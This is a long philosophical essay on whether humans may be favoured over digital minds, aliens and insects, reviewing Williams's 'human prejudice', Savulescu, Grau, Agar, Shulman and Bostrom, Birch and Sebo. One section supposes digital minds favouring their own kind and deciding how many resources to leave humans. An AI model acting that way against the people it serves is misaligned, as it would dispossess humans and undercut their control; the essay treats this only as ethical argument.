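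The conflict returns in full when resources are scarce. If the woman and the 100 digital minds have only $10,000 between them, her one ten-thousandth share is $1.

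## Is favouring our own species defensible?

Suppose a charity worker has $10,000 to give away, which can save the lives of either the woman or the 100 digital minds. She gives it to the woman because the woman is human. A limit on sacrifice doesn't justify her choice, because she isn't giving up anything of her own, and the woman may be a stranger to her. She is favouring her own species, which critics call speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought the analogy was a mistake.

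### No cosmic scale

Williams (2006) begins *The Human Prejudice*, a posthumously published lecture, with the old assumption that human beings have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers on the dignity of man shared it, and so did Luther, who thought mankind wretched but still of central concern to God. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell shared it too when he lamented how tiny and short-lived we are, because only someone who believes in a cosmic measure of importance can think we score badly on it.

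Williams denies that the universe has a point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. He thinks they are important to us. A person who rescues a human before a dog may think only that humans matter more to her and to the people she lives among, not that they matter more in absolute terms. That belief does not conflict with Sidgwick's claim that no individual's good is more important than another's from the point of view of the universe.

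### "It's a human being" as a reason

Critics say that favouring humans needs a reason, and that "it's a human being" is no more a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that, in practice, few racists or sexists offered bare race or sex as a justification. Some discriminated without defending themselves. Others, when challenged, made claims about intelligence or moral character that at least looked relevant, but were false and helped keep the system in place.

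We treat humanity differently. People openly support human rights, and when they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they try to rescue them without asking about their abilities. They don't seem to be relying on facts about language or culture either, since it is hard to see how the existence of literature bears on our eating pigs but not people.

Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove that we aren't prejudiced, since a prejudice that nobody tries to justify might just be a very deep one. He therefore asks what the critics would put in place of our preference for humans. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation*, thinks that killing a person is more serious because of mental powers such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why these properties should matter when being human doesn't. If the answer is that we value them,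 we value being human too. If the answer is that the world is better for containing rational creatures, the critic is relying on the cosmic measure again, with our own best qualities "being cheered on by the universe". On this argument, if someone says that only welfare matters, whoever has it, her view has no deeper foundation than the charity worker's.

Utilitarians often explain impartiality by imagining an observer who knows everything and cares about everyone equally. Williams thinks that taking on the suffering of every creature at once would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would want to destroy the planet. In his view, we have to care more about some beings than others to stay sane, and we should not treat this as a bias to correct.

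### The aliens

So far, no other species has been able to argue with us. Williams thinks the only question about animals is how we should treat them. He also thinks that anyone who took the same attitude to intelligent visitors from space would seriously underestimate the problem. Digital minds that could ask the charity worker for her reasons would be in the same position as those visitors.

Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's species or culture is destructive, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters would call on people to stand up for humanity. Everyone would understand this appeal, just as they understand a Basque separatist's appeal to other Basques.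 Williams concludes that loyalty to one's species is an ethical concept we already have. We seldom spell it out because no other creature can yet make the same appeal on behalf of its own kind.

Williams then makes the aliens' plan harsher. After a fair-minded study of our history, they conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe won't improve until they remove us. People who rely on universal principles might have to agree. If they were reluctant, their reluctance might, for all they could tell, be another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

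Williams's example shows that species loyalty makes sense and that many people would feel it, but not that it is right to act on it. Williams allows that people can argue about the merits of any group loyalty, and he mentions the lies and violence that such loyalties have often involved. His aliens also want to remove us because of our faults, which is closer to Dietrich's reason for replacing humanity than to Shiller's. Super-beneficiaries need not have anything against us. Someone might resist the aliens because she thinks their verdict on humanity is unfair, but that reason would not apply to beings who merely get more welfare from the same electricity.

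### Savulescu's and Singer's replies

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied to Williams in a chapter subtitled *What Do We Owe the Gods?* He considers the difference Williams saw between racism and favouring humans accidental. A racist could treat "he's white" as a basic reason without offering a theory about intelligence, and a defender of humans could offer a bad rationalisation, such as that humans have souls. Grau (2016) quotes the chapter at length in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work and never said that they had to work that way.

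That is a fair reading of Williams, but Savulescu's point still matters. A racist who tells no lies about anyone and says only "They're my people" would still be wrong to let strangers drown for the sake of someone of his own race. If so, the falsehoods racists tell can't be all that is wrong with racism, and a defender of species loyalty has to find some other difference between it and racism.

Savulescu also thinks moral reasons have a firmer basis than Williams allows. On his view, we have reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whether or not anyone disapproves of it. He says that on Williams's view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that this is a caricature. For Williams, people have a reason to do something if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already moves them, including their loyalties and emotional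 responses, so indifferent parents might well have a reason to care. Grau adds that if some reasons don't depend on what moves us, a reason to care about humanity could be one of them.

Savulescu's case is easier to make about pain, because almost anyone in agony can tell that it is bad, and a digital mind's agony would presumably be bad in the same way. But this doesn't settle whose pain to relieve first, since a father can agree that a stranger's toothache is as bad as his son's and still take his son to the dentist first.

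Singer and Savulescu object that Williams's nightmare counts against only negative utilitarianism. An observer who took on everyone's happiness as well as their suffering might find much to be glad about. Grau thinks such an observer would still be in torment, and compares the case to Dostoevsky's question of whether one would agree to make mankind happy if it required torturing a single child to death. But a utilitarian doesn't need anyone to feel everyone's happiness and suffering, just as a doctor who treats the most urgent cases first can weigh her patients' pain fairly without sharing it.

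Singer doesn't believe in a cosmic scale either. According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, he uses "the point of view of the universe" as a metaphor for the human capacity for equal concern for all sentient beings. This answers one of Williams's charges, but it doesn't give Singer's view a firmer foundation. Singer took from his teacher R. M. Hare the idea that if I say someone ought to do something, I must be willing to have it done whichever of the people affected I turned out to be. This is supposed to imply that everyone's preferences should be weighed equally. But Hare did not think reason requires anyone to make moral judgments, and Singer has written that giving almost all one's money to people in great need is neither irrational nor rationally required. By that standard the charity worker has made no mistake in reasoning, though Singer could still say that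 she did wrong.

Singer answers Williams's last question in a reply that Grau quotes: "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever decide that our species had to go. But if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject what he calls the tribal instinct. Savulescu is less definite. He says self-interest can give people reason to resist even when morality requires them to give way, but also that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line. Grau objects that appealing to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether a universal morality could justify resistance. The charity worker couldn't appeal to self-interest either, since she gains nothing from her choice.

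### Is "human" an arbitrary category?

By Grau's count, Savulescu says at least six times that species membership is arbitrary because it consists in chromosomal structure or the ability to interbreed. To show that species membership doesn't matter to us, he imagines that half the people we know turn out to have bodies made of silicon compounds instead of carbon ones, which probably wouldn't bother us much.

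Grau agrees that we wouldn't, but says the silicon people would still be human in the sense that matters. People had a concept of a human being long before anyone knew about chromosomes. It is the concept of the kind of creature we are, and it includes ideas about how to treat such creatures. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau takes Patrone to agree that Williams had more than biology in mind.

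Savulescu also claims that we really value personhood, and that we show this when we disconnect the feeding tubes of people in a persistent vegetative state. Grau answers with the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that we don't eat our dead. A corpse is neither rational nor sentient, so respect for those capacities doesn't seem to explain the custom. He also cites Elizabeth Anderson's point that we think a child has a right to learn language, but don't think a chimpanzee clever enough to learn it has the same right.

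Grau and Diamond have good answers to two objections. Someone who favours humans need not care about chromosomes, and many of our practices do express concern for humans as such. But that doesn't show that we ought to have these practices. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Grau quotes, grants that his own view can hardly justify our funeral customs, and asks whether this counts against the view or the customs. Grau and Diamond also don't answer the honest racist, because people have had everyday concepts of race that included ideas about how to treat members of a race. Grau claims too little to rule out dispossession. He argues that being human can matter morally, but doesn't try to say when or how much, and he allows that a non-human could have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

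*Slandering Speciesism* responds to Singer's comparison of speciesism with racism. It argues that most people think being human is sufficient for full moral status, but not necessary. For example, we readily accept the alien customers of the *Star Wars* cantina as our equals. The matching belief about race, that belonging to one's own race is enough to make someone an equal, is harmless. Racism becomes vicious when people also believe that outsiders deserve little regard.

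The distinction is useful, but the harmless belief can't justify the charity worker's choice. The woman already has full moral status in the utilitarian argument for transferring her money. She loses out because 100 others have that status too. Anyone who defends giving her the $10,000 has to say that humans may come first, and this is the kind of claim that makes racism objectionable.

People can hold that humans deserve special concern without being prejudiced, according to *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*. The paper defines a prejudice as a view that is irrational, careless of the evidence and ill-intentioned. It lists about twenty-five philosophers who endorse a special concern for humans or hold views that imply it. If a critic thinks that some of them are as intelligent, well informed and sincere as she is, she can't reasonably dismiss their view as a prejudice.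 The view could still be false, and the paper doesn't claim that it is true.

### How strong is the tie?

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, vary Williams's example of the burning building. They doubt that we would mobilise everything we had to rescue the humans inside if we heard that those humans were permanently unconscious. They think that if we could save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person, we ought to save the alien. But they think it might be permissible to choose the human if the human were conscious too.

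They suggest that shared history could justify this last choice. Humans together developed the capacities that make them persons, over a long biological and cultural history that no other species shared. But they think this justifies only a weak partiality, which applies once we have met our stricter duties to persons of any kind. On that view, being human might break a tie between one human and one alien, but it would hardly justify saving one woman instead of 100 digital persons.

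In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former supervisor, McMahan also considers shared species a weak tie, like shared race. He thinks how far we may favour someone depends on how important our relationship with them is. A parent has much stronger reason to protect her own child than a stranger's, but a person doesn't have significantly stronger reason to help a stranger from her own country than one from abroad.

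*Slandering Speciesism* gives the tie a much more basic role. To apply a rule such as "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", we must know who the others are, and that depends on what kind of being we take ourselves to be. The paper concludes that the kind that counts is our species, because it explains more about us than any other category we belong to. But the category that explains most about us need not be our most important tie. A woman's species explains far more about her than her marriage does, yet she has much more reason to rescue her husband than to rescue a human stranger.

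McMahan also points out that special ties strengthen our reasons to help people, but that our reasons not to harm people are almost as strong when we have no such ties to them. A mother has more reason to save her own child than to save a stranger, but her reason not to kill the stranger is about as strong as her reason not to kill her child. The charity worker might therefore be free to give her $10,000 to the woman, but not to steal it from the digital minds first. Similarly, species loyalty could help justify leaving one's property to humans or choosing to have human children. It does much less to justify a government cutting digital minds out of a public fund to which they have an equal claim.

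### Agar's case against creating our superiors

Humans can also favour their own kind by not creating rivals. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Nicholas Agar opposes posthumans for a reason that is at least human-relative, so a posthuman need not share it. Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012) develops the case for "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons.

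Many philosophers think no moral status higher than personhood is possible, because personhood is a threshold. On their view, everyone who can reason about what to do and answer for it has the same status, however well they reason. Agar compares moral status to placement in a language school, where small differences in students' Spanish don't affect which class they join but large ones do. The differences among humans may be too small to affect their status, while a post-person's lead over us might be large enough. He thinks we can't describe what would earn the higher status, because anyone who really understood it would already have it. On such questions he would defer to beings who think much better than we do, as a weak mathematics student trusts experts about a surprising result.

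A higher moral status would matter most in emergencies. Agar cites McMahan's suggestion that even if it were right to sacrifice one innocent person to save a large number of others, it might be wrong to sacrifice a post-person to save the same number of humans. He concludes that post-persons would be "morally needy" beings whose needs should come before ours. We have no obligation to create them, and if we don't, those needs will never arise.

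Unlike Williams, Agar grants that the superior beings could be right to put themselves first, so he advises us not to create them. His argument will not persuade a totalist, who thinks we should create beings whose needs we can meet very well.

### Two tests for a human privilege

Shulman and Bostrom propose asking whether discrimination between humans and digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy before anyone claims a special privilege for humans. Treating digital minds differently need not be akin to such a doctrine, since they may differ greatly from us. For example, a mind that can't feel cold has no complaint if nobody heats its building. But this reason doesn't apply to digital minds that closely resemble human ones, and it can't justify giving a being less because it has weightier needs.

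The charity worker does badly on this test. If she had said "because she's white", nobody would defend her, so she has to explain why species is different from race. Pugh and colleagues discuss John Cottingham's proposal that partiality is justified when it has a place in most plausible blueprints for human flourishing. Family loyalty meets this condition, but the evidence suggests that societies do better without racial loyalty. Pugh and colleagues object that racism would then be acceptable if it helped a society flourish. Cottingham's test also counts only *human* flourishing, so it excludes digital minds from the start.

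A more promising difference concerns power. Williams notices that many people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and disapprove of it in dominant ones, though he doesn't pursue the reason. It is probably that loyalty helps weak groups survive but helps strong groups keep their advantages. Humans would be dominant when the first digital minds appeared, but might be a small minority a few years later. "Stand up for humanity" would sound like a supremacist slogan at first and more like Basque separatism later, so human privilege would be easiest to defend when humans could no longer enforce it.

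Shulman and Bostrom also consider a principle that doesn't mention species and allows us to favour beings closely integrated into our communities and social lives. Something like this seems necessary to justify states spending more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But it would include digital minds who worked among us as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants, and we might have closer ties to them than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

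Suppose a nurse can help either a digital colleague she has worked with for ten years or a fisherman in Chile whom she will never meet. A principle of favouring one's own community supports helping the colleague, and if she accepts that, she no longer puts humans first. If she still thinks she should help the fisherman because he is human, then community was not her real reason for favouring humans.

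### Three other displacements

Williams ends the summary of his lecture, posted in *Bernard Williams* (2013) on the blog Man Without Qualities, by proposing that we argue from what we care about and consider who might belong with "us". One way to do this is to vary who displaces whom. In each case below, the newcomers get 100 times as much welfare from the same resources as those they displace.

In one case, the newcomers are our enhanced biological descendants. Each generation of parents chooses further genetic changes for its children, until people need little food, live for a thousand years and hardly suffer. In another, engineers scan volunteers' brains and run digital copies of their minds. The copies remember their childhoods, miss their mothers and still get bored, but they cost very little to keep. The last case reverses the roles. Humans died out long ago, and digital minds have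 lived on Earth for thousands of years, with their own cities and music. Then someone creates humans who can live very well on a bowl of rice a day and would benefit far more from the planet's resources than the digital minds do.

| Who displaces whom | Loyalty to humans | Attachment to existing beings | Impartial totalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated digital minds displace humans | Favours the humans | Favours the humans | Favours the digital minds |
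| Enhanced descendants displace unenhanced humans | Raises no objection if the descendants still count as human | Favours the unenhanced humans | Favours the descendants |
| Digital copies of human minds displace biological humans | Depends on whether the copies count as human | Favours the biological humans | Favours the copies |
| More efficient humans displace digital minds | Favours the humans | Favours the digital minds | Favours the humans |

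If the newcomers took everything and the others starved, most people would probably object, even if those who starved were digital minds, and even if the newcomers were their victims' own grandchildren. Species loyalty can't explain this, because it favours humans who displace digital minds and gives little reason to object to the grandchildren. People seem to object to the redistribution mainly because of what happens to the individuals who lose everything, whatever they are.

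The views are easier to tell apart when the replacement is peaceful. Someone who would regret digital minds replacing humans, but welcome humans replacing digital minds, is loyal to humanity. Someone who would regret both is attached to what already exists, as Cohen was. A totalist would welcome either replacement, provided the newcomers were happier.

The copies are the hardest case for a defender of species loyalty. They could be much more like us psychologically than our enhanced descendants, and they share the human past up to the scan, so they seem to be part of the history that Pugh and colleagues appeal to. If the silicon neighbours count as human for Grau, it is hard to see why the copies shouldn't. Shulman and Bostrom mention a principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. That principle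 alone doesn't forbid favouring biological humans, since we may favour our own child over a stranger's even though both have the same status. But someone who accepts the enhanced descendants and rejects the copies seems to care about descent or flesh, and will find it harder to answer Savulescu's charge that the category is arbitrary.

### When digital minds are loyal too

If humans may favour humans for being their own kind, digital minds may favour digital minds for the same reason. *Slandering Speciesism* accepts something close to this. It holds that aliens able to make agreements with us would probably care about their own kind much as we care about ours. We would then have to recognise them as our equals, along with members of their species too young or too ill to make agreements.

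Williams quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. Williams had in mind aliens who want to eat us, with whom it would be crazy to debate rights. The remark also fits two groups who each want the same sunlight for their own kind. Each has a reason to hold out that the other need not accept.

Some limits on favouring one's own kind would apply to both humans and digital minds. If McMahan is right about harm, loyalty to each other would not justify digital minds in taking the homes of living humans. It could still justify them in sharing everything they produced only among themselves, voting for their own interests and creating only digital minds. Humans could then lose most of their share of the future without anyone doing more than the charity worker did.

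Suppose an arbitrator who is neither human nor digital has to settle the dispute. If each side appeals only to its own kind, she has no reason to prefer either appeal, so she has to consider who was there first, who promised what, who needs the resources and who would benefit more. Some of these considerations may favour humans, but the last favours super-beneficiaries by definition. Species loyalty can therefore permit humans to resist dispossession, but it can't show that they have the stronger claim.

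Williams could reply that there is no such arbitrator, and that humans only need reasons that make sense to humans. But digital minds might one day decide how many resources to leave us, and an appeal to loyalty would give them a reason to keep those resources for themselves. Williams considers that we and the aliens might be too different to share a life, in which case the best we could do might be a pact to live apart and not attack each other. Both sides could accept this without giving up their loyalties, but they would still have to agree on how to divide resources, and loyalty would lead each side to favour itself.

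## Can one widen moral concern and still put humans first?

Someone can reject species loyalty and still expect humans to come first. She might think that ants and digital minds matter for their own sakes, but that a human can suffer more than an ant and has a richer mind than any computer. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) doubt that this position is stable. They review three recent books that call for much greater concern for animals and AI systems. They think each book contains arguments that could drastically lower humanity's moral standing, but recommends only mild measures.

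### An argument from insects and an argument from AI

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong offer two arguments, each combining a moral principle with a factual claim. In the argument from insects, the principle is that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for conscious states that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The factual claim is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity for such states. At a millionth each, the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects would together have the capacity of 10¹³ humans, 1,250 times the present population of 8 billion.

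Choosing a smaller fraction doesn't easily avoid the result. If each insect had a billionth of a human's capacity, insects together would still have the capacity of 10 billion humans.

The argument has two gaps. The principle covers how much concern we owe one insect, but adding up what we owe to all of them takes a further premise. A large capacity for pleasure also doesn't mean that resources would do much good. If nobody knows how to make insects happier, giving them a human's $10,000 might achieve nothing, in which case they would not be super-beneficiaries.

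The argument from AI is aimed at people who don't measure moral importance by pleasure and pain. Its principle is that beings who can consciously deliberate about what to do at least as well as humans deserve at least equal rights, and its factual claim is that AI systems will soon have this ability. Equal rights threaten human priority when the new rights-holders are very numerous and want the same things as humans, as in the basic-income case, even though such rights don't put anyone above humans. The phrase "at least equal" also leaves open whether better deliberators should have stronger rights than ours.

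### Birch's precautions

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch tries to find rules that people with different moral views could accept. Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report, Birch holds that we ought not to cause sentient beings gratuitous suffering. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if we haven't taken proportionate precautions against it. If the evidence suggests a realistic possibility that a being is sentient, we must consider what precautions would be proportionate. Birch thinks this applies to all adult insects, and to AI systems with certain features that some scientific theories associate with consciousness.

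He leaves it to democratic processes, such as citizens' panels, to decide what is proportionate. He suggests panels of 150 to 450 members, who would hear the evidence and debate whether a proposed measure was permissible, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that this favours humans without justifying the preference. No ordinary panel would think it proportionate to raze London to save the insects and other animals that die there every year. But far more animals than people live in London, and Birch's principles don't explain why the panel would be right. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine instead giving each species seats according to its population, its probability of being sentient and its degree of sentience. If insects had a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience, they would get about a hundred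 seats for every human one. A panel of 450 would then have four or five human members.

Birch could reply that humans have to decide because insects can't deliberate. That is true, and it explains why humans will probably come first, but it doesn't justify putting them first or excluding digital minds that can deliberate. Birch lets panels choose whether to include representatives of animal or AI interests.

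Birch also says we should err on the side of caution. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that whether this favours insects depends on which error we most want to avoid. Suppose a runaway trolley will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. Someone most worried about ignoring real suffering might sacrifice the neighbour, while someone most worried about killing a person for the sake of creatures that may feel very little would save him. They add that John Stuart Mill wanted strong evidence of harm before society restricted anyone's liberty, a form of caution that protects existing human practices.

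They then imagine "Birch₁", a philosopher who accepts Birch's principles, expects human panels to violate them, and recommends something far more radical. They suspect Birch would not want to follow him. Birch can resist by saying that wrongly sacrificing a human is worse than wrongly sacrificing an insect colony. This is sensible, but it is a judgment about how much humans matter, so the appeal to caution can't support it.

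### Sebo's rebugnant conclusion

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, is much more willing to decide by numbers. For simplicity, he assumes classical utilitarianism, on which welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. He then applies Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion to different species. On this view, when we must choose between creating humans and creating ants, we should create the ants if they would have more pleasure in total, all else equal.

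For example, a million humans with a million units of pleasure each have a trillion units in total. Two trillion ants with one unit each have twice as much. No ant's life is remotely as good as any of the humans' lives, but on this view the ants would make the better world.

Sebo accepts this conclusion in principle. He says one could avoid it by denying that human and ant well-being are comparable, that the greatest total well-being is best, or that we must always do what is best. But he would rather accept it than give up these parts of utilitarianism. He argues that every moral theory has some implausible implications. He also thinks self-interest, bias towards our own species and difficulty in grasping large numbers would make this one seem wrong to us even if it were right.

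Sebo also considers beings that are very unlikely to be sentient. Suppose there are 10³⁰ microbes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being sentient and, if it is, a billionth of a human's capacity for pleasure. Together they have the expected capacity of a trillion humans. Sebo calls this problem "Pascal's bugging", after a thought experiment in which a mugger promises ever larger rewards until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems worth paying for. One could avoid the problem by ignoring extremely small probabilities, but that wouldn't justify putting humans ahead of digital minds whose welfare was well established.

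### Reasons to keep humans for now

Sebo doesn't recommend replacing people with ants. We know roughly how to give good lives to humans and other large animals, but not to insects. Many insects have huge numbers of offspring, most of which die young, so a larger insect population might contain more suffering than pleasure. We also rarely have to choose between only large animals and only small ones, because realistic policies lead to a mixture of both.

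The other main reason is humanity's influence on the distant future. Sebo thinks that whether vast numbers of beings eventually have good lives probably depends on whether humans survive and learn to look after them. For example, climate change might lead to more small animals and, if their lives are good, more total pleasure. But if it also makes humans less likely to survive long enough to spread good lives beyond Earth, it could still be bad overall.

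Sebo recognises that these reasons are temporary. If we learned how to help insects on a large scale, we could no longer use our ignorance as an excuse. He says that even if utilitarianism permits us to favour creating beings like ourselves in the near future, it might not in the far future. Spreading life through space could mean building habitats for humans and animals, or large solar-powered networks of artificial minds. He thinks the artificial minds could be much more numerous and have much better lives. He expects that the best future population will probably consist of either far more beings that are much smaller than us or far fewer that are much larger, and he compares the larger ones to utility monsters.

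Humans might lose their special role even sooner if digital minds became better than we are at looking after the future. A utilitarian would then have no reason to keep humans as caretakers, and could justify giving humans a share of resources only by the welfare of the humans themselves. Sebo's practical reasons therefore give humans much the same protection as they have in Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, where humans keep what they need for as long as they are useful.

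### How much consideration, and how much priority?

In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo relies less explicitly on utilitarianism. He argues that many nonhumans deserve moral consideration and that humans might not always take priority. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, he gives four views a real chance of being true: that insects and AI systems matter for their own sakes, that every being that matters has an equal stake in life, that the value of different lives adds up, and that equal interests count equally whatever a being is made of and whenever it lives. If all four are true, we should apparently let a trolley hit a human stranger instead of two ants.

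They acknowledge that each of the four views could be plausible without all four being plausible together. If each had an independent 30% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 0.8%. But if every insect would count as much as a human in that case, 10¹⁹ insects would still have the expected weight of 80 million billion humans. Anyone who calculates expected value this way can't dismiss the possibility merely because it is improbable.

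Sebo moderates his conclusions in two ways. He thinks our relationships with people near us, and our greater ability to help them, can justify giving them some priority. He compares humanity to someone still being educated, who has both a right and a duty to invest in herself so that she can do more for others later. He also recommends policies that are good for humans and nonhumans alike, such as ending factory farming and developing AI slowly and cautiously. But he thinks that if we can eventually devote most of our resources to nonhumans sustainably, we might have a duty to do so.

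Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why we should assume that Sebo's principles let us meet our own needs first. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, they say, his advice is like telling a murderous slave owner to beat and lynch his slaves slightly less often. The comparison is a little unfair, because Sebo explains that too sudden a sacrifice might leave us less able to help anyone. But that explanation justifies meeting human needs only as far as this keeps us useful. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think his framework may be compatible with humans living modestly as maintenance workers among server farms that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful minds, an arrangement few people would describe as putting humans first.

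Policies that benefit everyone are the obvious place to start. Ending factory farming, for example, may be good for both people and chickens. But such policies can't settle who should get resources when interests conflict. If the same electricity can keep either a human or 100 digital minds alive, no policy gives all of them what they need.

Sebo's chapter *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022, published in an Oxford handbook in 2026) separates consideration from priority more clearly. He argues that we should extend at least some consideration to quintillions of beings, for two reasons. First, earlier generations were often wrong about what it takes to matter and which beings have it, and we are probably making similar mistakes. Second, we are creating new kinds of beings and affecting many more of the existing ones. He proposes considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering,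 while giving priority, all else equal, to those more likely to matter.

This rule favours humans over insects, because we are much surer that humans are sentient. It would stop favouring humans over digital minds once we had equally good evidence that digital minds are sentient. Sebo hasn't finished working out how to set priorities, and his *Curriculum vitae* (2026) lists a planned article on the subject, "Bats, Bees, and Bots".

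In *The rebugnant conclusion* (2026), a Vox interview with Sebo, the interviewer calls the conclusion a reductio of utilitarianism, because humans are biologically disposed to ensure their own survival and can't be expected to care more about insects. Sebo replies by comparing insects with people in other countries and future generations. He says their combined interests outweigh ours, all else equal, but we may still give ourselves some priority because of our relationships and practical limits.

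A country may care about foreigners and still spend more on its own schools than on theirs. Similarly, people can extend moral concern to digital minds without treating them exactly as they treat humans. But this analogy supports only a limited priority for humans, since most people would deny that a country may ruin the climate for everyone else because its own citizens come first. By the same reasoning, humans might be entitled to keep something for themselves without having first claim on everything.

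Sebo also replies that rejecting total welfare as the measure wouldn't restore human priority. He imagines a world with a great many insects and a few advanced AI systems, where the insects have the most welfare in total and the AI systems have the most on average, so humans come first on neither measure. If AI systems were so complex and numerous that they had the most on both, he thinks a range of reasonable views would give them priority, all else equal. Whether we should put them first would still depend on relationships and practical details.

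### Pressure from above and below

A defender of human priority has to give a reason for putting humans before insects that doesn't also put digital minds before humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously self-serving" to claim that humans are just above the threshold that gives us priority over every other animal, and that no higher threshold could give another being priority over us.

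Suppose we could score the ability to reason about one's life, with ants at 1, humans at 120 and some digital minds at 10,000. Someone might set a threshold at 100 and give the interests of beings above it precedence over the interests of those below. A human's interests would then outweigh those of any number of ants. But if the difference between 1 and 120 matters so much, it is natural to ask why there shouldn't be another threshold at 5,000.

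Giving up thresholds removes that problem, but then nothing stops large numbers of insects from outweighing us. Weighting beings' interests by their degree of moral status doesn't clearly prevent this. In Sebo's chapter, Peter Singer would save an elephant over a mouse because the elephant can suffer more, while Shelly Kagan thinks its suffering also matters more. If an insect had a millionth of a human's capacity for suffering and each unit of its suffering counted for a thousandth as much, 10¹⁹ insects would still slightly outweigh 8 billion humans. On Kagan's view, a digital mind with both a greater capacity for suffering and a higher status would also have two advantages over a human.

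### Can humans be at the top for a good reason?

Perhaps the threshold is personhood and no moral status is higher, as philosophers who think Agar's post-persons are impossible believe. This view is a good answer to the charge that we chose the threshold to suit ourselves. But it makes digital persons our equals, so although no human would rank below a digital mind, humans wouldn't come first. And if there were as many digital persons as in the basic-income example, they would vastly outnumber us.

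Others might look for something that digital minds lack. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, they would not have the right kind of consciousness for personhood. They think this problem is worse for the most advanced systems, which are swarm-like. Such a difference could remain however intelligent the systems become, because a more intelligent swarm might still not be a person. But this objection might not apply to a single, lasting digital mind whose experiences are much like ours, such as a copy of a human mind.

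In response to Sebo's book, Semplici (2026) asks whether a being must have experienced embodied agency and responsibility to enter the moral circle. This requirement might exclude many digital minds, though perhaps not one that lived in a robot's body and was responsible for its actions. Requiring responsibility would also exclude human babies. We could include babies because of their relationships to responsible adults, but then we would need to explain why a digital mind's relationships to such adults don't count.

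One could also limit how small claims add up, so that no number of ants' deaths outweighs a human's. This depends on what makes an ant's death a small claim. If it is small because a human loses a million times as much by dying, then a human's death would be a small claim beside that of a digital mind with a million times as much to lose. If losing one's life is never a small claim, however simple the life, then enough ants' deaths could outweigh a human's after all. One could say that a human's death is serious in itself and an ant's isn't, but that again requires a threshold just below humans. Hong's priority for groups avoids giving everything to either insects or digital minds, but only with a suitable formula.

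One could instead justify putting humans first by our relationships with one another, without claiming that humans have superior capacities. But even if those ties justified counting every human a thousand times over, the insects' total of 10¹³ would exceed the humans' 8 × 10¹². People can also form ties with digital minds. The remaining book under review, *Animals, Robots, Gods* by the anthropologist Webb Keane, describes how people adapt old customs to new beings, and quotes an entrepreneur who called the language model GPT-3 a god. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong add that AI systems might become especially good at attracting worship, devotion or romantic love. People who felt this way could put AI first for the same reasons others give for putting humans first.

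Caution about radical change may be the best short-term answer. In a comment on his blog post about the essay, Schwitzgebel (2025) grants that there is a case for a principled conservatism, in the tradition of Edmund Burke, that avoids spoiling what is already good. Since we know little about which beings are sentient, a reform on the scale of razing London could do enormous harm without any benefit. But this argument supports leaving things alone only if they are already good. If insects suffer as much as the argument from insects allows, the world may already be terrible. Conservatism is more persuasive as a reason not to create billions of digital minds before we know what we would owe them.

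### What the two reviewers disagree about

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that if certain common moral principles are correct, humanity deserves much lower priority, given what scientists are learning about animals and what engineers may soon build. In the 2025 draft of *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, they took no stand on whether to accept that conclusion or reject the principles. In the published essay, they describe themselves as "of two minds". One is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that implies this. They don't say who holds which view.

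Two philosophers can write the same essay and agree on what follows from what, yet lean in opposite directions. Neither seems to have missed a step that the other could point out. They disagree about whether to be more confident in the principles or in human priority, and another proof that the principles conflict with human priority wouldn't change that.

Other arguments could still settle the question. Evidence that insects feel nothing would undermine one of the factual claims. An independent reason for a threshold just below humans would help the author who wants to keep human priority, and a good explanation of how mere bias produces our confidence in that priority would help the other. Both authors are tentative, and their disagreement shows only that the existing arguments haven't settled the question for them.

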